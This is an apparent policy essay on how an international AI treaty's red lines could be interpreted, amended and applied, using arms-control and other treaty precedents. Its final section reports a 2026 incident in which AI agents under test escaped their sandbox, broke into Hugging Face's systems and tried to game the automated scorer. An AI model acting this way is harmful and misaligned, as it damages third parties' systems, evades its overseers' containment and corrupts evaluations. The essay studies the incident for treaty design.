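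Several arms treaties already allow provisional application of their central rules. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) reproduces the relevant clauses. A state that ratifies the Convention on Cluster Munitions can declare that it will observe the ban at once, before the treaty enters into force. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state can make the same declaration about the treaty's main export rules as early as the day it signs.

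When 22 states signed the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Europe on 19 November 1990, they also signed a protocol that put some provisions into effect immediately, including the one that created the Joint Consultative Group. This gave them a forum for the dispute over Soviet tanks in naval units, which they settled almost 17 months before the treaty entered into force. In July 1992 they began applying the whole treaty provisionally, because some Soviet successor states had not yet ratified it.

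An AI treaty could use the same interval to test its definitions on real systems while every government can still refuse to ratify. But a government that already gets most of a treaty's benefits provisionally may feel less pressure to settle.

### Syria in 2013

Provisional application made the Chemical Weapons Convention apply to Syria only weeks sooner. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria announced on 12 September that it intended to apply the convention provisionally, and it formally joined two days later. The convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October, after the usual 30 days.

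The convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed the idea. The OPCW's Director-General treated Syria's declaration as a request and passed it to the members for consideration, as OPCW (2013) announced on 13 September. No member objected. The council then stated that the convention's provisions had immediate effect for Syria and ordered inspections to begin by 1 October, 13 days before the convention formally entered into force there.

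Lawyers might find this a weak precedent. The International Law Commission holds that other states must expressly accept a declaration of this kind, and that a lack of objection is not enough. Yet its example is Syria's declaration, on which the members stayed silent. The council's decision might count as acceptance by its 41 members, but the convention had 189 parties at the time. The council also said that its decision set no precedent.

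Political pressure probably explains most of the speed. On the day Syria joined, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for its weapons, and Syria was trying to avoid an attack. An AI developer's government would rarely face that kind of pressure.

### Domestic law and the easy exit

A government that applies a treaty provisionally may take on obligations that its parliament has not approved. It generally cannot then cite its own law to justify breaking them. The International Law Commission recognises an exception only where the government's consent plainly violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance. Cautious governments therefore limit their obligations in advance. For example, some free trade agreements let a party apply them provisionally "if its constitutional requirements permit".

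Such limits can themselves cause definitional disputes. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally to the extent that Russian law allowed, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators awarded former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion under the treaty. A Dutch court annulled the awards in 2016, finding that Russian law did not allow this kind of arbitration. An appeal court restored them in 2020, more than 25 years after Russia signed the treaty.

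The United States would face this problem with an AI red line. A president could perhaps order federal agencies to observe the red line from the day of signature, but would probably need an act of Congress to stop a private company from training a model. Provisional application would then cover the government's own systems but not most frontier models.

States can also end provisional application easily. The commission chose not to set a minimum notice period, and it accepts that in some cases provisional application may end as soon as the other states receive the notice. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a government could observe a training limit for a year and drop it as soon as its leading company was ready to exceed it. Negotiators can prevent this by writing a notice period into the treaty, though a government that wanted an easy exit would resist that.

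### An earlier start does not speed up later changes

Provisional application brings a treaty into operation sooner, but it does not by itself speed up later changes to the treaty's definitions. The commission states that provisional application "cannot result in the modification of the treaty's content". Syria, for example, had to declare its chemical weapons under the definition the other members had been using for years.

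Suppose states sign an AI treaty, need two years to ratify it, and apply it provisionally from the first day. Six months after signature, a new kind of system appears that the treaty's red line does not clearly cover. If the members take 21 months to respond, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with Novichoks, they will decide 27 months after signature. Provisional application lets them start up to 18 months earlier, because without it they might have had no body to discuss the problem until month 24. But they still need 21 months to settle the definition, while AI keeps changing.

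States can also apply a later change provisionally once they have agreed on it. In May 1996 the CFE members reached a compromise on equipment limits near the northern and southern edges of the treaty's area. They applied parts of it from the same day, although all of them still had to approve the document. Members of the UN's tourism organisation also provisionally applied an amendment to its statutes that too few states had ratified. In both cases provisional application removed the wait after the decision but did not shorten the negotiation before it, which took up most of the time in the Novichok case and in the dispute over chemical mixtures.

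### Treaties with an expiry date

Drafters can also force governments to revisit a definition by giving the treaty an expiry date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement capping training compute might end. It assumes that China and the members of NATO sign the agreement, and recommends a five-year term. During that term, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

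Finke borrows this two-stage structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and later adopted limits in the Montreal Protocol. In his version the limits come first, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, and the members postpone only deciding when to relax them.

A fixed date is easy to verify, and Finke finds good precedents for it, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Companies that expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last year preparing for larger training runs, and opponents of the cap would know when to lobby.

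He would also let a party leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, so a party that gave notice when its rival started building could leave by the time the rival finished. Four months is short notice for a treaty, but it is long enough for AI time horizons to double at the faster rate.

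Five years seems too long to leave a compute cap unchanged. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a developer at the end of the term could get 243 times (3⁵) as much out of the same number of operations. A cap might slow that growth by limiting experiments, but Finke himself expects better algorithms and data to keep improving models under it. The parties would need a way to lower the cap during the term.

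The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow give mixed evidence on whether expiry leads to revision. START, the first treaty to cut the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, counted the warheads actually on each missile, instead of assigning a fixed number to each type of missile as START had. START's approaching expiry probably helped bring about this change, although New START took effect 14 months after START lapsed. When New START neared its own expiry in early 2021, the two governments extended it by five years without changing its terms. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

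An expiry date therefore forces governments to choose, but they may keep the old text or let the treaty lapse. It also favours any government that dislikes the treaty, because it only has to wait. A milder method is to schedule a review. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, required a conference after eight years to consider whether new technology made changes necessary. Eight years was a sensible interval for battleships, which took years to build.

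For AI, it might be better to keep the treaty permanent and put the expiry date on a definition. For example, a training limit could fall automatically each year, which would give everyone who wanted to train larger models a reason to negotiate. Under MIRI's thirty-day rule, by contrast, a deadlock restores the old limit. The default when members fail to agree probably matters more than how often they have to negotiate.

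### Which delay each device removes

| Device | Delay it removes | Delay or risk it leaves | Time in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersessional decision | The wait for the next regular meeting | Deadlock, if one objection can block the decision | 13 days for the OPCW council's plan for Syria |
| Tacit acceptance | The wait for governments to accept a change in writing | The negotiation before members adopt the change | Usually 18 to 24 months after adoption at IMO |
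| Adjustment by qualified majority | The wait for the last opponents, and for ratification | A full amendment for anything the treaty does not yet cover | Just over 8 months after adoption in London in 1990 |
| Provisional application | The wait for ratification before a treaty or an agreed change takes effect | The negotiation over each later change, and sudden exits | Up to 30 days saved for Syria |
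| Expiry date | Indefinite postponement of a review | An unchanged extension, or no treaty at all | 14 months between the end of START and the start of New START |

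## Whether interpretation can keep an AI red line meaningful

Faster procedures shorten the wait before and after a decision, but states still have to agree on what their words mean. A pessimist could argue that they will never manage this in time for AI:

1. An AI red line needs precise terms, or nobody can tell when a state or company has crossed it.
2. Precise terms go out of date as AI changes.
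3. Treaty bodies take longer to settle what a term means than AI takes to change.
4. So interpretation after entry into force cannot keep an AI red line meaningful.

Each premise is true of some red lines, but the conclusion follows only for a red line of which all three are true.

### How far each premise holds

Lawmakers often leave terms imprecise, and courts can still apply them. Members of the 1946 whaling convention later banned commercial whaling, but the convention lets any member permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception for a programme that planned to kill about 850 minke whales a season in the Antarctic, and Australia sued. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice declined to define scientific research in general. It asked whether the programme's design, including the number of whales killed,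 was reasonable for its stated aims, so it did not need to find out what individual officials privately wanted. The court decided by 12 votes to four that Japan's permits did not qualify for the exception.

The vague term worked because a court had the power to apply it. But the case took almost four years, and both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Where no court or council can decide, each government decides how a vague ban applies to its own companies. An AI red line therefore needs either fairly precise terms or a body that can rule quickly on vague ones.

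Capability thresholds go out of date much more readily than rules about purpose or behaviour. But even wording that lasts can lead to more and more disputes as the number of AI agents grows. Suppose one agent task in a million raises an unanswered question, such as whether a particular message counts as human approval. Ten agents each doing 100 tasks a day would raise such a question about once every 2.7 years, while ten million agents would raise a thousand a day. No conference of diplomats could handle that many, so companies and national regulators would have to answer most of them, perhaps differently in each country.

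Treaty bodies are slow compared with AI, since a time horizon would roughly double or triple even in the seven months of the Soviet tank dispute. But delay is most harmful when the disputed activity continues in the meantime. A treaty could require a developer to hold off on its plans for, say, 90 days once another party formally questioned whether a red line covers them. The developer's government would then want a quick answer, much as Moscow did when Western states withheld ratification of the CFE Treaty. Rivals would be tempted to challenge everything, so the treaty would have to limit how many challenges each party may bring. If the parties still disagreed after 90 days, the developer could go ahead.

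### What counts as an agreement between the parties

Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can clarify a term at any time if they all agree, either by a later agreement or through their practice. In 2018 the International Law Commission finished 13 conclusions on how this works, and the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces them.

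The agreement can take almost any form and doesn't have to be legally binding, as long as the parties share an understanding that they know about and accept. A clear and specific understanding carries more weight. The members of an AI treaty could therefore settle what "copy" means in a one-page statement.

Some of the other conclusions are less convenient for AI, because only the conduct of states counts as practice under a treaty. If every leading developer applied the same threshold for years, that might help show what governments had accepted, but it would not establish the treaty's meaning by itself.

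A government's silence can count as consent to other states' practice, but it may not be presumed to mean that the government accepts an interpretation by an expert body set up under a treaty. If states want a technical body's interpretations to bind them, they should say so in the treaty. If the parties only agree not to apply a rule for a while, they have not interpreted it.

Interpretation runs into the most trouble when members adopt resolutions by a divided vote. Australia had relied on resolutions in which the whaling commission, the convention's decision-making body, discouraged killing whales for research where other methods would do. The court held that many of these resolutions could not count as a subsequent agreement because some members, including Japan, had not supported them. This ruled out the wording that would have helped Australia. Resolutions passed by consensus could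 help with interpretation, but they were too weak to help Australia because they only asked members to consider whether other methods were feasible. The court did hold that Japan had to give the recommendations "due regard", though it did not have to follow them.

*Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* concludes that negative votes ruled out most of the resolutions as evidence of the parties' agreement. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* states that resolutions of a body in which every member sits form part of the parties' practice and can therefore aid interpretation. A contested vote may thus have some influence on a court, but it is poor evidence that the outvoted state agreed.

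For the same reason, it is hard to treat the OPCW's 2021 vote on aerosolised chemicals as an agreed interpretation that binds Russia. If 150 members of an AI treaty voted that a red line covers a new kind of agent, the United States and China could vote against that reading and reject it. Drafters can avoid this by expressly allowing members to adopt binding interpretations by vote. World Trade Organization members have been able to do so by a three-quarters majority since 1995, but they have apparently never used this power.

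### Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

An interpretation chooses among the meanings a text can reasonably have, while an amendment changes the text. Suppose a treaty bans using more than 10^24 operations to train a model. The parties could agree that the total includes operations used to generate artificial training data, because the wording allows either reading. But they could not lower the limit to 10^23 through interpretation, however good their reasons. That would require an amendment, or a simplified procedure if the treaty provides one.

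Words leave more room for interpretation than numbers do. In 2009 the International Court of Justice ruled that an 1858 treaty letting Costa Rica navigate a river "for the purposes of commerce" covered boats carrying tourists. The parties had used a general term in a treaty with no end date, so the court presumed that they expected its meaning to change. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, later agreements and practice can help show whether the parties intended this. Drafters could settle the question in an AI treaty by writing that "AI system" includes designs not yet invented.

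States sometimes stretch a text much further. Under the UN Charter, a substantive decision of the Security Council needs the "concurring votes" of its five permanent members. But since the 1940s the council has passed resolutions on which one of them abstained, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. The practice looks like an amendment if the Charter is read literally. However, the International Law Commission presumes that states acting in this way mean to interpret their treaty, and notes that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty by practice alone.

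Even when every party agrees, the distinction between interpretation and amendment matters to people who were not part of the agreement. In April 2001, arbitrators under the North American Free Trade Agreement broadly interpreted a promise of fair treatment for foreign investors. Less than four months later, the American, Canadian and Mexican governments issued a joint interpretation that narrowed it. The arbitrators followed it but said that, if forced to choose, they would have called it an amendment. The distinction also matters to legislatures, because governments normally don't need their approval to adopt an interpretation.

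Three governments that wanted the same result agreed on a definition in about the time it takes AI's time horizon to double. The new definition also reduced their own obligations, and governments find that kind of change easiest to agree on.

Drafters must choose between a number, which interpretation cannot update, and a general term, which can adapt to new technology but gives states more to argue about.

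### Quick changes that emptied a rule

A government can also use quick reinterpretation to weaken a rule. The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space. On 6 October 1985, Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, said in a television interview that the treaty allowed both sides to develop and test defences based on "new physical concepts", which would include lasers. A record published by the US State Department quotes him as saying that "only deployment is foreclosed", with some exceptions.

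The disagreement was partly about the word "currently". Article II described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional, narrow reading of what the treaty allowed, "currently" showed that these parts were examples from 1972, and the ban also covered whatever replaced them. On the broad reading, the ban on development and testing covered only those parts. In a separate agreed statement, the two sides called for talks on limits if anyone created systems based on "other physical principles".

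Both camps in the ABM Treaty dispute claimed to be following the text. Irish's *SDI and the ABM Treaty* quotes Pentagon official Philip Kunsberg, who was "astonished by the rather large gap" between the treaty and what people attributed to it. It also quotes the columnist Anthony Lewis, who thought the new interpretation should embarrass "the most brazen lawyer in town".

McFarlane seems to have announced the broad reading before the government had finished discussing it. The CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985), an agenda for 11 October, scheduled 40 minutes for senior officials to discuss the treaty. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)*, McFarlane told Reagan that the purpose was to review how the government "should interpret" the treaty's limits.

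Opposition came quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, the Soviet Union said that carrying out the American programme would violate the treaty. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the new reading would gut it. Many European members of NATO also objected, and before the end of October George Shultz, the secretary of state, promised that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice. From late 1987 Congress refused to pay for tests that the narrow reading prohibited. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993, almost eight years after the government had announced the broad one in an interview.

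Legally, one party's reading of a treaty cannot be a subsequent agreement if the other party rejects it. But the Soviet Union could not have forced the United States to abandon its reading, and the treaty's standing commission could not decide anything without American consent. Allies and Congress did more to preserve the ban than the treaty's procedures did.

A later American reinterpretation, for drones, had a better justification. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an export control arrangement, not a treaty, and its 35 members decide by consensus. They apply a strong presumption against exporting missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The United States proposed milder rules for slow drones, but not every member agreed. In July 2020 it announced that it would apply them anyway to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. These include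 the Reaper, its best-known armed drone, which has a top speed of less than 500 kilometres an hour.

The policy loosened further without any change to the regime's text. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed more flexibility for exports to close partners, and that September the Trump administration said it would review large drone exports much as it reviews crewed aircraft exports.

Supporters can fairly say that the regime's founders in 1987 were thinking of missiles carrying nuclear warheads, and that a slow drone that returns to base is more like an aeroplane. China, which is not a member, was selling armed drones to countries the United States had turned down. The United States was arguably correcting an outdated definition that the consensus rule had kept in place. However, it did so alone and for a product it wanted to sell, and other members could now do the same for their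 own products. A government whose leading AI company was about to cross a red line would be in a similar position, and could probably find a technical reason why the line did not apply to that type of model.

AI companies can change their own rules even faster, because they need nobody else's consent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links safeguards to what its models can do. One threshold in an earlier version was a rise of about a thousandfold in effective training compute within one year, as much as developers achieved in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more arithmetic.

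Even a threshold this specific leaves room for dispute over the measure and the baseline. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 sounds like a crossing, but METR measured something different from what the threshold specifies and compared it with progress in 2024 and 2025.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April 2025 OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There is a case for both changes, since a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. But they also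 show that the consequences of crossing a threshold can be weakened without moving the threshold. Treaty members could likewise leave a definition alone and relax the duties attached to it.

### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

Drafters could let a majority of members widen a red line but require unanimity to narrow it. They would also have to forbid any party to act on a narrower reading before the members had approved it. A government in the United States' position in 1985 would then have to persuade the other members first or openly break the treaty.

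A ban can also be too broad. Wassenaar's members made that mistake with intrusion software and needed 31 months to correct it. Under a one-way rule, a majority could easily make such a mistake, and a single holdout could stop the others from undoing it. If states had banned models at the level of GPT-3 in 2020, one government could still be keeping that ban in force. Governments would foresee this and insist on very narrow wording at the start, so the rule might produce weaker red lines.

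It is also not always clear which reading is tighter. Suppose members must decide whether a ban on unauthorised cyber operations covers an AI system that protects a hospital by disabling the server attacking it. Including the system would widen the ban but might leave hospitals less safe. Members would have to argue about which voting rule applied before they could vote.

A more cautious version would let two-thirds of the members widen a red line for two years, after which the wider reading would lapse unless they renewed it. Narrowing the original line might require a four-fifths vote, published evidence and a waiting period of several months. Members could then correct mistakes in either direction. The states with the leading developers would still worry about being outvoted, and might accept such a rule only for questions that did not decide whether their companies could keep training.

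### The Hugging Face intrusion

No treaty body has yet had to apply an AI red line to a real incident, but an event in July 2026 illustrates what that would involve. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents in the test got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the main dates.

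| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publish theirs |

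METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 took part in the attack.

Suppose a treaty had already been in force under which each party must prevent "unauthorised autonomous cyber operations" by anyone in its territory. Its members would have had to answer at least these questions:

1. **What is an operation?** Besides Hugging Face, the agents entered four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026). In two of these they only read what was there.
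2. **Were the agents autonomous?** OpenAI's staff had set them hacking tasks, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.
3. **Whose authorisation counts?** OpenAI had authorised the test and deliberately switched off some safeguards for it. Hugging Face had authorised nothing.
4. **Must a person have known or intended it?** OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken in until about a week later.
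5. **If carelessness is enough, how much?** Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.
6. **Who is responsible?** The treaty would bind the United States rather than OpenAI, so the members would have to decide what the government should have done to prevent the attack.
7. **How many breaches were there?** The answer could be one, or one for each organisation the agents entered, or about 700.

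National laws already give different answers to some of these questions. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm analysis, compares British computer crime law with data protection law. The main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Nobody has tested how that applies to someone whose agent chose the target by itself. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes a possible legal gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system.

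British and EU data protection law defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to certain consequences, such as unauthorised access to personal data, and it expressly includes accidents. A company's duty to report a breach is the same whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. Lawmakers wrote this definition years before such agents existed, so it is good evidence that a definition based on effects can survive a large change in technology.

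An AI treaty could borrow the approach. Each party might have to ensure that AI systems developed in its territory do not enter computers without the owner's permission, whether or not anyone intended it. This wording would remove the questions about autonomy and intent and make the owner's permission what counts. The parties would still have to decide how careful a government and its companies must be. They could adapt the test from the whaling case and ask whether the design of OpenAI's evaluation, including its containment and monitoring, was reasonable for measuring what the models could do. They would also need an exception for trivial cases, because otherwise an agent that opened one unprotected file would put its country in breach.

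The fact-finding went fairly quickly, and the independent report came out 41 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI helped the investigators by giving them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. A government that wanted to hide something would share less. Even OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July, and Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, which would matter in judging how autonomous they were.

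The account of what the agents were trying to do also changed during those six weeks. OpenAI said in July that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. If a red line depended on an operation's purpose, members who ruled in July would have relied on the wrong purpose.

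Agreeing on what the words cover would probably take much longer, because the answer would apply to every later incident. If carelessness counted as a breach, the United States would be responsible for the security of more leading developers than any other country would. If only intentional acts counted, a government could let its companies run dangerous tests and call the results accidents. A body as quick as the one that settled the Soviet tank dispute would decide in February 2027, counting from Hugging Face's disclosure. If it took as long as Wassenaar's members took to settle the intrusion software question, the case closest in subject, it would decide in February 2029.

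A body could save time by deciding only what the case requires. It could rule on the entry into Hugging Face's systems without deciding whether reading an exposed account counts as an operation, just as the whaling judges did not have to define scientific research. But under a consensus rule, the United States could block even a narrow ruling against itself. To prevent this, the treaty would have to let the other members, or a court, apply its terms to a particular case without the accused state's consent.
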